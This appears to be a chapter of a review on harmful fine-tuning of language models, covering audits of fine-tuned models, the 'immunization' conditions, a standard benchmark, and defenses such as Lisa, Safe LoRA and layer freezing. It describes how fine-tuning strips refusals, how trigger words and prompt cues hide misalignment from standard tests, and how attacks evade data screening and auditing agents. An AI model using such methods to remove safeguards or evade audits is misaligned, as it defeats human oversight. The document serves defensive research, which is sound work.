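None of this explains why training on flawed code should strengthen a malicious character when the model could have learned only to write flawed code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the reason as contested. It also argues that ordinary safety tests are poorly suited to the question because they measure a model's behavior at one moment, not what the fine-tuning changed. Its own test compares each fine-tuned model with the original, and each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

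### Checking the finished model

Since harmful fine-tuning can start from data that looks harmless, a provider has good reason to test the finished model as well. Qi and colleagues recommended this in 2023, and Microsoft now does it. A standard test would catch a model that complies with every harmful request, but it is much less reliable when the misbehavior depends on the prompt. One model that Qi and colleagues tested had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on their ordinary test requests and 63.3% when they added three particular words to each request.

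That model was deliberately deceptive, but the same thing can happen unintentionally. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told them to format their answers as Python text. With the same prompt, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

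Repairing a model can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues had found that further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment on their test. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples and got models that passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the original coding data. They also revisited the security-course control with the newer GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when test prompts contained cues from the training data. The control had appeared aligned partly because the original test lacked such cues.

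A provider could use the training data it holds to design a better test. Egler and colleagues tried this with an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job over many steps and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and adapt a standard safety test to what it found. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful fine-tuned models, all trained through OpenAI's service on data that passed its screening, and on each of five benign ones.

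The table shows how often the agent detected the harmful models with different tools, at a threshold that allowed false alarms in at most 1% of audits of benign models.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| Standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and standard test | 35.6% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% |
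| All of these with the adapted test, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Reading the training data clearly helps, and so does adapting the test to it. With all its tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. But the exact percentages are fragile, because there were only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. When the agent could not run code, its detection rate at that false alarm rate fell to 4.2%, although at a 5% false alarm rate it detected about as many harmful models as it did with all its tools. Combining several audits of the same job may be more dependable. When a second agent reviewed ten audits that had used only the data and questions to the models, it detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

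Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One of the benign models, trained on a language with little available text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and the model trained on Alpaca may also have become less likely to refuse them. A provider would want to know about such models but would probably not want to treat a customer who meant no harm as an attacker.

Wang and colleagues suggest examining the model's internals as well as its answers. Their toxic persona component distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and sometimes became more active before ordinary testing detected the misalignment. A hosting provider has the access needed to examine a model this way. But they found the component by studying this particular kind of misalignment, so it may not reveal other kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

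Egler and colleagues don't consider their auditor ready for use by itself, because attackers could still often evade it. It would also raise many false alarms at scale. If 10 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, an auditor that matched their best single-audit results would catch five or six and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. The provider would then need another way to tell the harmful jobs from the harmless ones before refusing to serve a customer's model.

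## How a shared problem statement and a shared test took shape

By early 2024, a few groups had proposed defenses against harmful fine-tuning, but they had no agreed way to judge whether a defense worked. A fine-tuned model might give no harmful answers because the defense had preserved its refusals or had left it unable to write a coherent sentence. Two groups supplied much of the common framework. Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University and colleagues set out conditions a defense should meet. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at Georgia Tech classified the defenses and helped establish a standard experiment.

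### Four conditions for a defense

The conditions come from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that the attacker has enough training budget to fine-tune a model but not to train one from scratch. Safeguards inside a released model could not stop an attacker who is able to train their own.

Such attackers, or at least people with similar aims, already existed. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models, and got 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". These are only keyword matches, and many of the models were for role-play or research. Some were built on pretrained models that had never been trained to refuse. The search turned up no models trained explicitly for fraud or other crimes.

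The framework calls a model immunized if it meets four conditions: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

Resistance is the ability to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Let M be the original safety-trained model and M\* the immunized one, and let M\*(t) be the immunized model after t steps of training on harmful data, D_harmful. A function f measures how harmful the model's answers are, and φ is the highest level the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires that

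f(M\*(t), D_harmful) ≤ φ for every t

so that no amount of training makes the model too harmful. Weak resistance allows the attacker to succeed eventually, and the defender tries to delay this for as long as possible:

maximize t such that f(M\*(t), D_harmful) ≤ φ

If t exceeds the number of training steps the attacker can run, the defense works in practice. By this measure, the Llama 2 chat model whose safeguards failed after five steps in 2023 had very little resistance.

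Stability means that immunization doesn't itself damage the model. If g measures ability and D_ref is a set of harmless tasks, then

g(M\*(0), D_ref) ≈ g(M(0), D_ref)

The immunized model should also be no easier to jailbreak than the original.

Generalization matters because the defender won't have the attacker's data. A defense built with one set of harmful examples must resist training on another set with no examples in common. For in-domain generalization, both sets contain the same kind of material, such as toxic comments. For cross-domain generalization, which is harder, a defense built with toxic comments might have to withstand training on answers to dangerous questions.

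Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model. After t₁ steps on a harmless dataset, D_ok, the immunized model should do about as well as the original does after t₂ steps, and the two numbers should differ by no more than a small tolerance, ε:

g(M\*(t₁), D_ok) ≈ g(M(t₂), D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

This condition is optional, because a model that no one can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But Rosati and colleagues expected that honest users who needed to fine-tune such a model would want to undo the defense.

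They tested a simple defense against the conditions. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat to make refusals more probable and harmful answers less probable, then fine-tuned it on harmful answers from BeaverTails. After 75 steps, GPT-4 rated the model's answers 1.22 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, the same as the original model's before any attack. The defense also preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary text. It therefore showed stability and some resistance, but it failed on trainability because the model could no longer learn the harmless task of turning descriptions of video games into structured data.

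The sample answers show that the harmfulness score stayed low because the immunized model stopped producing coherent text. When asked how to clog someone's toilet, it refused before the attack, but after 75 steps it produced only disconnected words. Rosati and colleagues did not count this as proof of even weak resistance, because the attack was short and an attacker could have tried other training settings.

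They recommended much tougher tests for future defenses, covering a wide range of learning rates and dataset sizes. They also recommended attacking with a category of harm left out of the defender's data, and trying adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of how the defense works.

Other researchers have since tried to give weak resistance a more rigorous mathematical basis. Gradient-based training is slow when the loss, the quantity being minimized, curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, because no single step size suits both. A defender can try to give the loss for harmful fine-tuning this shape. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that the speed of harmful fine-tuning depends on the size of the gradients as well as on how uneven the curvature is. It therefore proposes placing the model on a plateau, where that loss is nearly flat.

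### The survey

Huang and colleagues first posted their survey in September 2024, partly out of frustration with a "miserable submission experience" in which reviewers rejected papers on harmful fine-tuning, sometimes because they had misunderstood the problem. The survey lists common objections, with answers that other authors could use in replying to reviewers.

It also defines the problem in a way that makes experiments easy to set up. A customer uploads a dataset in which a fraction p of the examples is harmful and the rest is ordinary task data. Setting p = 0 gives benign fine-tuning, and setting p = 1 gives the kind of wholly harmful dataset researchers used in 2023.

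Huang and colleagues took two goals for defenses, resistance and stability, from Rosati's group but changed the meaning of stability. In their survey, a defense is stable if the fine-tuned model does about as well on the customer's task as it would have without the defense, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues called trainability. A defense can therefore do well on both of the survey's goals and still damage abilities that the customer's task doesn't use.

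Huang and colleagues also defend the survey's focus on hosted fine-tuning. They argue that if users fine-tune and run a model themselves, the company that released it isn't clearly responsible for its answers, and that defending such a model is very hard anyway. The difficulty is a good reason to start with the easier problem, but liability matters little to the victim of a scam written by a retrained open-weight model. Rosati and colleagues had started from the opposite view, that a model is "fundamentally unsafe" if someone can easily remove its safeguards.

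#### Defenses by stage

The survey sorts defenses by when they act. An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training, a fine-tuning-stage defense changes the customer's fine-tuning run, and a post-fine-tuning defense repairs the fine-tuned model. The survey's latest version adds a pretraining stage. The table counts the defenses the survey lists as examples.

| When the defense acts | Early version of the survey | Latest version |
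|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment stage | 5 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning stage | 8 | 17 |
| Post-fine-tuning | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 38 |

In both versions, just over two-thirds of the defenses act during or after fine-tuning (11 of 16, then 26 of 38). Their main users are hosting providers, though a company could also apply them to an open-weight model that it fine-tunes itself. They don't protect against someone who downloads a model to make it harmful. The other 12 defenses in the later version could in principle help with both hosted and downloaded models.

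The count doesn't show how well the defenses work or whether any company uses them. Some defenses could also fit more than one category. For example, one method adds a component during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, and the survey lists it under post-fine-tuning. Moving it would change two rows of the table but not the total of 26.

Sorting by stage also doesn't show which attacks a defense can stop. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort attacks and defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. The attacks include some that plant a hidden trigger in the model. In their tests, defenses from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

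#### How quickly the field grew

Researchers responded quickly to the 2023 experiments. Of the 16 defenses in the early version of the survey, 14 appeared between February and early September 2024. The other two are older than the experiments. One was a general method for preventing models from forgetting earlier training, which Huang and colleagues included because it could also serve as a defense.

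During 2024, attack research also moved from openly harmful data to data that looks harmless or gets past screening. Later versions of the survey add defenses that aim to make a model useless if someone fine-tunes it for harm. They also cover harmful fine-tuning of other kinds of models, including ones that process audio or generate gene sequences.

### The usual experiment

Most of these defenses needed a test, and many papers used some version of the same one. It appears in nearly complete form in *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), which introduced one of the earliest alignment-stage defenses. The experiment has four steps:

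1. The researchers take a small pretrained model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and give it safety training on dangerous questions with safe answers from BeaverTails. One copy gets ordinary safety training and another gets the defense.
2. They assemble a customer's dataset of 1,000 examples. At p = 0.1, this contains 900 examples from SST2, a set of sentences labeled as positive or negative, and 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails.
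3. They fine-tune each copy on the mixture, using LoRA.
4. They ask each model 500 new harmful questions from BeaverTails and compute the harmful score with the BeaverTails classifier. They also measure accuracy on 500 new SST2 sentences.

They then repeat the experiment with other harmful ratios, dataset sizes, models and tasks. The usual alternatives to SST2 are AG News, in which the model sorts news articles by topic, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

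The table gives the SST2 results from Huang, Hu and Liu.

| Harmful ratio (p) | Harmful score, no safety training | Harmful score, ordinary safety training | Harmful score, Vaccine | Accuracy, ordinary safety training | Accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.2 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 0.05 | 81.0 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 77.6 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4% | 93.8% |
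| 0.2 | 79.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2% | 95.0% |

At p = 0.1, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 7.0 points and accuracy by 0.6 points. At p = 0.2, the reduction in harmful score shrank to 3.4 points. Anyone with modest hardware could run the same test on new defenses and rank them against these figures.

Reporting both harmful score and accuracy also helps identify defenses that work by preventing the model from learning. Huang, Hu and Liu tested an older method for reducing forgetting, and its harmful score stayed at 50.6 whatever the harmful ratio p. But its accuracy at p = 0.2 was only 80.6%, about 14 points below that of the model with ordinary safety training.

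The harmful scores are harder to interpret. The model with ordinary safety training scored 48.6 even when the customer's data was harmless, and adding 10% harmful data raised this by less than seven points. The Vaccine model scored 43.8 before it had seen any customer data. After training on the harmless customer data, the model with no safety training scored 34.2, lower than either of the others. It may have learned to answer everything with a sentiment label, in which case its low score would reflect a failure to answer the question.

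### Limits of the experiment

In the *Vaccine* experiment, the safe answers, the harmful training examples, the test questions and the classifier all come from BeaverTails. Several later alignment-stage defenses also train on harmful BeaverTails answers, so the defender practices on the same kind of data the attacker uses. Huang and colleagues tell researchers to use different examples for defense, attack and testing. This prevents reuse of the same examples, but the experiment still tests only in-domain generalization.

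The attack also varies little between papers. The survey lists the kind of attack each defense paper used, and at least 28 of the papers tested only plain harmful data, plain benign data or a mixture. Few used data designed to get past screening. The usual experiment also has no screening step, so it represents a provider that trains on openly harmful data without checking it. If the provider screened the data with the BeaverTails classifier, only about 8 of the 100 harmful examples in the standard dataset would reach the model, at the miss rate that Huang and colleagues measured.

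Testing with fixed training settings is reasonable for a hosted service but not for an open-weight model, whose users can change those settings. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning method or the starting weights, one at a time. Protection weakened substantially, and in many cases the immunized model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. Most of this evidence comes from image models, with some from language models. Huang and colleagues have themselves called for a more comprehensive benchmark and cite TamperBench, a 2026 toolkit for stress-testing safeguards, as an early attempt.

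Another gap is the narrow range of model sizes tested. The *Vaccine* experiments used models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, and later papers mostly stayed near that range. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the success of attacks depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with size, so results on small models may not carry over to the much larger ones that companies offer.

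The shared test was still in use in September 2026. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) tested a new fine-tuning-stage defense on SST2, AG News and GSM8K. They again used 1,000 training examples and took the safe answers, harmful examples and test questions from BeaverTails. The models were newer, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the harmful ratio went up to 0.5.

The developers had already given these models safety training, and the extra safety training in the first step made two of the three less safe. The harmful score rose from 55.3 to 78.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 43.4 to 54.6 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Training on BeaverTails may have partly overwritten the developers' safety training, as benign fine-tuning can. The high starting scores also suggest that the test uses strict questions or a strict classifier, since these were finished commercial models.

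This changes what counts as success. With half the SST2 data harmful, Entesari and Fazlyab's defense kept the Llama model's score at 77.6, compared with 91.0 without a defense. They count this as preserving safety because it matches the model's score after the extra training, but it is still 22 points worse than the score of the model Meta released.

Their results for older defenses also show that a ranking from one version of the experiment may be a poor guide to the ranking in another. In the original paper, Vaccine had lowered the harmful score on SST2 at p = 0.1 from 55.2 to 48.2. On the smaller Qwen model, with the same task and harmful ratio, the score was 43.7 with ordinary safety training and 60.4 with Vaccine. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Vaccine, because its safety training ran for 20 epochs and the ordinary version for only three. If training on BeaverTails can raise the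 harmful score, the extra epochs may explain some of the difference.

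## Defenses applied during or after a customer's fine-tuning

A provider that runs a customer's fine-tuning job can add to the training data, change the prompt, limit how far the weights move, or repair the model before serving it. Researchers had tried an inexpensive version of each idea by the end of 2024. Several of these defenses still help when a customer weakens a model's refusals by accident, but they help much less when the customer does so deliberately.

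### Mixing in safe examples

The simplest defense is to add some refusals to the training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, shortly before the October 2023 experiments, on models that had never had safety training. They fine-tuned LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on 20,000 instruction-following examples from Alpaca, and the resulting model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. They then added between 100 and 2,000 examples that paired harmful requests with safe answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these, roughly 2% to 5% of the data, made the model's answers much less harmful and barely changed its scores on standard ability tests.

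Adding more safety examples made the model overcautious. With 2,000, it was too cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds. Models whose safety examples used harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose examples used instructions.

Qi and colleagues used the same safety data in 2023 to protect GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already refused harmful requests. Adding 10 safe examples to 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 72.1%. Adding 50 cut it to 26.4%, and adding 100 cut it to 23.0%, still well above the original model's 1.8%. Safe examples also gave only partial protection against benign fine-tuning. On Alpaca, 250 of them cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better. Qi and colleagues weren't surprised, because the original model had learned to refuse through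 RLHF, and imitating some refusals may not be as effective.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from adding safe examples on Llama 2, but only when they made up a reasonable share of the data. Adding ten to 100 harmful examples lowered the harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.06 out of 5. Adding ten to the 50,000 examples of Alpaca lowered the score only from 2.25 to 2.04.

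A provider can control the share of safe examples, but it can't anticipate every kind of harmful request. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned models on grade-school math and found that safe examples cut compliance almost to zero on harmful requests written in a style similar to the examples. But the examples gave little protection against 100 requests that mixed harmful content with math problems. The model had refused almost all of these requests before fine-tuning.

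### Alternating between two datasets

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a method from the Georgia Tech group behind the survey, gives the provider more control over the balance between safety and the customer's task. The basic version, which the group tried first, alternates between training the model on safety data and training it on the customer's data. With 500 steps on each, this cut the harmful score from 51.6 to 46.0 when 10% of the customer's data was harmful. But the safety steps add to the provider's computing time on every job, and when only 100 of every 1,000 steps used safety data, the score was 48.4.

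Huang's team noticed that the weights moved a long way during each stretch of training on the customer's data, and suspected that this drift was the problem. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving away from where the previous stretch ended:

Safety steps: find w̃ₜ₊₁, the w that minimizes f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

Customer steps: find wₜ₊₁, the w that minimizes h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

- f is the loss on the safety data, and h is the loss on the customer's data.
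- wₜ and w̃ₜ₊₁ are the weights at the end of the previous stretch.
- ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two sets of weights.
- ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With ρ = 0, Lisa is plain alternation.

With the penalty, the harmful score at p = 0.1 was 40.2. The undefended model scored 34.6 after training on harmless data alone, so Lisa prevented about two-thirds of the increase that the harmful examples caused. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 94.8%, almost the same as without a defense, and training took about 8% longer.

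Most of this safety came from the penalty. When Huang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the safety data, the average harmful score across five ratios of harmful data fell to 32.5, lower than for the full method, but accuracy also fell, from 94.8% to 87.0%. A model that changes little during fine-tuning keeps its refusals but learns less of the customer's task.

Later tests found this trade-off harder to manage. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran Lisa on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 20% harmful data. Lisa cut the average harmful score from 11.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 92.4% to 74.2%. Using the same model with half the data harmful, Entesari and Fazlyab found that Lisa kept accuracy above 99% but reduced the harmful score only from 91.0 to 88.7. The two papers used different classifiers, so their scores aren't comparable, and both teams were promoting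 rival methods. Even so, the results suggest that a provider would have to tune Lisa for each model and perhaps for each job.

### Changing the prompt

Lyu and colleagues' own defense, which takes almost no extra effort, is to leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it when serving the model. A safety prompt, which Llama 2's developers recommend, is a standing instruction that tells the model to be helpful but safe. The usual practice is to use the same prompt during fine-tuning and afterwards.

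They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model on the math problems of GSM8K. They then gave it 400 harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to comply. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the table shows the results.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Prompt when served | Math accuracy | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | Safety | 6.5% | 0.0% |
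| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety | Safety | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain | Safety | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Training with the safety prompt made the model less safe than leaving it out altogether. Adding the prompt only after training kept most of the gain in math and almost all of the safety. A plausible reason is that the model's new behavior is partly tied to the format in which it was learned, so a prompt absent from training still produces the older, more cautious behavior.

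The damage is still in the model, since the same fine-tuned weights had a harmfulness rate of 11.0% with the plain prompt and 1.1% with the safety prompt. Emergent misalignment can depend on the prompt in the same way, but here the dependence helps the provider, as long as the provider controls the prompt. The protection is weaker against an automated jailbreak method, under which the fine-tuned model with the safety prompt added at the end complied 15.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original model with that prompt.

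The method is well suited to the case Lyu and colleagues designed it for, in which a well-meaning company fine-tunes a model and then sets a fixed prompt for its users. But a customer who wants harmful answers and can write the prompt would leave out the safety instruction.

### The first few words of an answer

In June 2024, another group found a more specific reason why refusals are easy to remove. Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal, even without safety training.

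In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of starting a model's answers with a refusal. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests, but to only 2.1% when they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Safety training could therefore achieve most of its visible effect just by making such openings more likely.

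To see whether it does, the researchers compared the two models token by token along a set of harmful answers. At each position they computed the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here v runs over all possible next tokens, and P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities the two models give v. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so the models differed mainly in how they began a response. After a harmful opening, the safety-trained model continued much as the pretrained one would.

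Training methods do little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't normally include examples of this. RLHF scores the model on its own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

Harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi's team trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest at the start of each answer. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Safety training is superficial in the sense that it mostly affects how answers begin, which helps explain the 2023 results.

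Qi and colleagues turned this finding into a defense applied during fine-tuning. Their training objective discourages large changes from the original model's probabilities for the first few tokens and constrains later tokens much less. They found that it could reduce the damage from fine-tuning attacks. It likely also hinders some legitimate tasks that depend on the first token, such as sentiment classification, where the first word may be the whole answer.

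Not all safety training has this problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that presents the safety data in stages. The staged version lowered the probability of unsafe tokens throughout an answer. Between token positions 20 and 100, its average effect was 2.7 times as large as the standard method's. The model also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. However, a model that resists those attacks may not resist fine-tuning, which can change the later tokens as well.

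Other researchers have tried to hold the model's behavior steady on whole safety examples instead of particular tokens. The method from Entesari and Fazlyab compares the model's loss on each safe answer with its loss before fine-tuning and limits how many answers may get much worse:

(1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ 1{Δℓᵢ > τ} ≤ α

Δℓᵢ is the increase in loss on safety example i, τ is the largest acceptable increase, and 1{…} equals 1 when the increase exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The method sets α to 0.05, so the loss may increase by more than τ on at most 5% of the n examples. In practice, it uses a smooth approximation that is easier to train with. If a training step would break the 5% limit, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps the step within it. The limit is meant to prevent a few kinds of request from becoming much less safe while the average still looks fine. The method roughly doubles the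 time per training step.

### Freezing the layers that carry refusals

Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that freezing only the weights thought to produce refusals, while fine-tuning the rest, doesn't work well as a defense. Huang and colleagues cite this result in the Lisa paper. Li and colleagues instead proposed freezing a band of middle layers that they found help a model distinguish malicious requests. Layers are the successive stages of a model's calculations, and a model often has 32 or more. Freezing the middle layers largely preserved refusals in their tests, but those tests didn't include training on openly harmful question-and-answer pairs.

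In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues ran that test on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Then they ran it and the original on the same text, replacing the output of one layer at a time in the fine-tuned model with the original's. From a certain layer onwards, this restored refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took this as a sign that the first 18 of its 32 layers were the ones to protect.

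They froze those layers and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. The Llama model then refused at most 1% of harmful requests, down from at least 92% before the attack, and the other five models refused at most 4%. When they instead froze the layers that Li and colleagues had recommended for specific models, those models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests.

The fine-tuning had disabled refusals in a different way. In the Llama model, a transplant now restored refusals at the 27th or 28th layer instead of the 15th. Protecting the place where a model computes refusals therefore may not preserve them.

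However, a safety classifier called Llama Guard rated the answers of all six models less harmful after an attack with freezing than after one without it. For one 13-billion-parameter model, the share of unsafe answers fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the safe answers contained a legal or ethical warning but none of the phrases that the researchers counted as a refusal.

Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data. On Llama 3.1 8B, it preserved refusals with ten harmful examples but not with 25. When 5% of a hundred-example dataset was harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but cannot stop someone who can choose how much harmful data to include.

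### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also let the customer's run finish and then try to remove the harmful part of the change. Safe LoRA does this without any further training or data. It relies on developers often releasing both a pretrained model and a safety-trained version of it. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract one set of weights from the other:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

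The difference, V, shows what chat and safety training changed. They then build a second matrix from it,

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If ΔW is the update that LoRA fine-tuning added to the layer, CΔW is a version of it that emphasizes the directions in which safety training changed the weights most. Safe LoRA measures how similar ΔW and CΔW are:

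similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. A low value means fine-tuning moved the layer in a direction unlike that of safety training. If the value is below a threshold, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW; otherwise, it leaves the layer unchanged.

After Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA cut its harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.055, almost exactly the original model's 1.058. But the method changed every layer, and purely harmful data teaches nothing worth keeping, so the provider could have achieved nearly the same score by discarding the whole update.

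Hsu's team ran a better test of Safe LoRA by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples of dialogue summarization mixed with 100 harmful ones, then applying the correction to about 11% of the layers. The harmfulness score fell from 2.63 to 1.30. Fine-tuning had raised the summarization score from 34% to 50.7%, and the correction lowered it only to 49.8%. Adding ten safe examples to the training data did nearly as well, with a harmfulness score of 1.32 and a summarization score of 50.2%. Safe LoRA had a clearer advantage on Alpaca, where it reduced the harmfulness score from 2.25 to 1.09.

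A defense lowers performance on the customer's task more when the task is hard to learn. The table shows Entesari and Fazlyab's results from fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on data that was half math problems and half harmful examples.

| Version of the model | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 43.0 | 28.0% |
| After extra safety training | 35.0 | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned without a defense | 63.7 | 63.3% |
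| Fine-tuned with Lisa | 53.2 | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then repaired with Safe LoRA | 35.8 | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuned with Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 36.0 | 26.7% |

Safe LoRA returned the model to its earlier level of safety, but the model gained no ability in math. Entesari and Fazlyab's method kept some of the gain, though far less than the customer would have had without a defense. On the sentiment task, all of these methods kept accuracy above 95%, but the model had already scored 94% before fine-tuning, which left too little room for improvement to test whether the defenses limit what the model learns.

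Antidote, another 2024 method from Huang's group, prunes the weights it identifies as harmful after fine-tuning is complete. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the average harmful score on Llama 3.1 8B from 11.5 to 1.5, slightly better than Lisa. But pruning can evidently also reduce performance on the customer's task. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 84.9% on the sentiment task and, at p = 0.1, from 83.0% to 71.5% on news classification. The losses were much smaller on Qwen 2.5, at about one point on the sentiment task.

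Zhang's team tried to avoid this trade-off by applying the repair only when needed. Their method, SLDR, trains a small LoRA add-on in just two layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The system compares the model's internal representation of each request with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests, and switches on the add-on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, this brought the average harmful score down to 0.08 with almost no loss of accuracy. The score was still only 0.2 when all the fine-tuning data was harmful.

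This is the best result among these repairs, but the switch leaves the damaged model unchanged. SLDR works more like a filter on incoming requests than a repair of the weights, and it depends on recognizing harmful requests. With a known jailbreak that disguises requests, its harmful score was 61.5, compared with 66.8 for the undefended model.

The choice of layers also mattered less than one would expect from the design. Training the add-on in all the other layers gave harmful scores of 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 and 0.2 on Mistral 7B, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the chosen pair of layers.

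### Training settings

The 2023 experiments had already given reason to distrust results from a single set of training conditions. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca generally did more damage with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on their ten examples designed to encourage obedience raised its harmfulness rate to 7.3% in a short run and 87.3% in a longer one. A defense that looks successful after a short run may therefore have faced only a weak attack.

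Prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each request, have a similarly large effect. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on the same math problems with five templates. When the training and test templates matched, the harmfulness rate ranged from 11.0% to 57.5%, depending on the template. Two papers may therefore report different results for the same defense because they formatted their prompts differently.

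The strength of the attack also depends on the size of the dataset and the model, not only on the share of harmful data. Zhang and colleagues kept the harmful share at 10% and increased the dataset from 500 to 2,000 examples, which raised the undefended Llama model's harmful score from 3.5 to 30.7. With 1,000 examples, the score was 3.2 for Qwen 2.5 and 49.4 for Mistral 7B.

Lee and colleagues repaired fine-tuned models by splitting each fine-tuning update into components ranked by size and removing the largest two. After short runs that trained only part of each layer, this restored the refusal rate to between 76% and 100% on four models. Ordinary changes to training, not intended to defeat the repair, made it less effective. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three epochs but only 35% after eight. Letting fine-tuning change more of each layer reduced the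 recovery to 74%. A provider can limit the number of epochs, but some customers need longer training for difficult tasks.

### Accidents, hostile customers and open weights

A provider that only wants to prevent accidents has several reasonable options. Mixing in safe examples takes little extra work and is easy to combine with a safety prompt added after training. Freezing layers can protect against a few unnoticed harmful examples, and Safe LoRA is useful when the customer's task doesn't require large changes to the model. None of these guarantees that the model will be as safe as it was before fine-tuning, so the provider still needs to test it.

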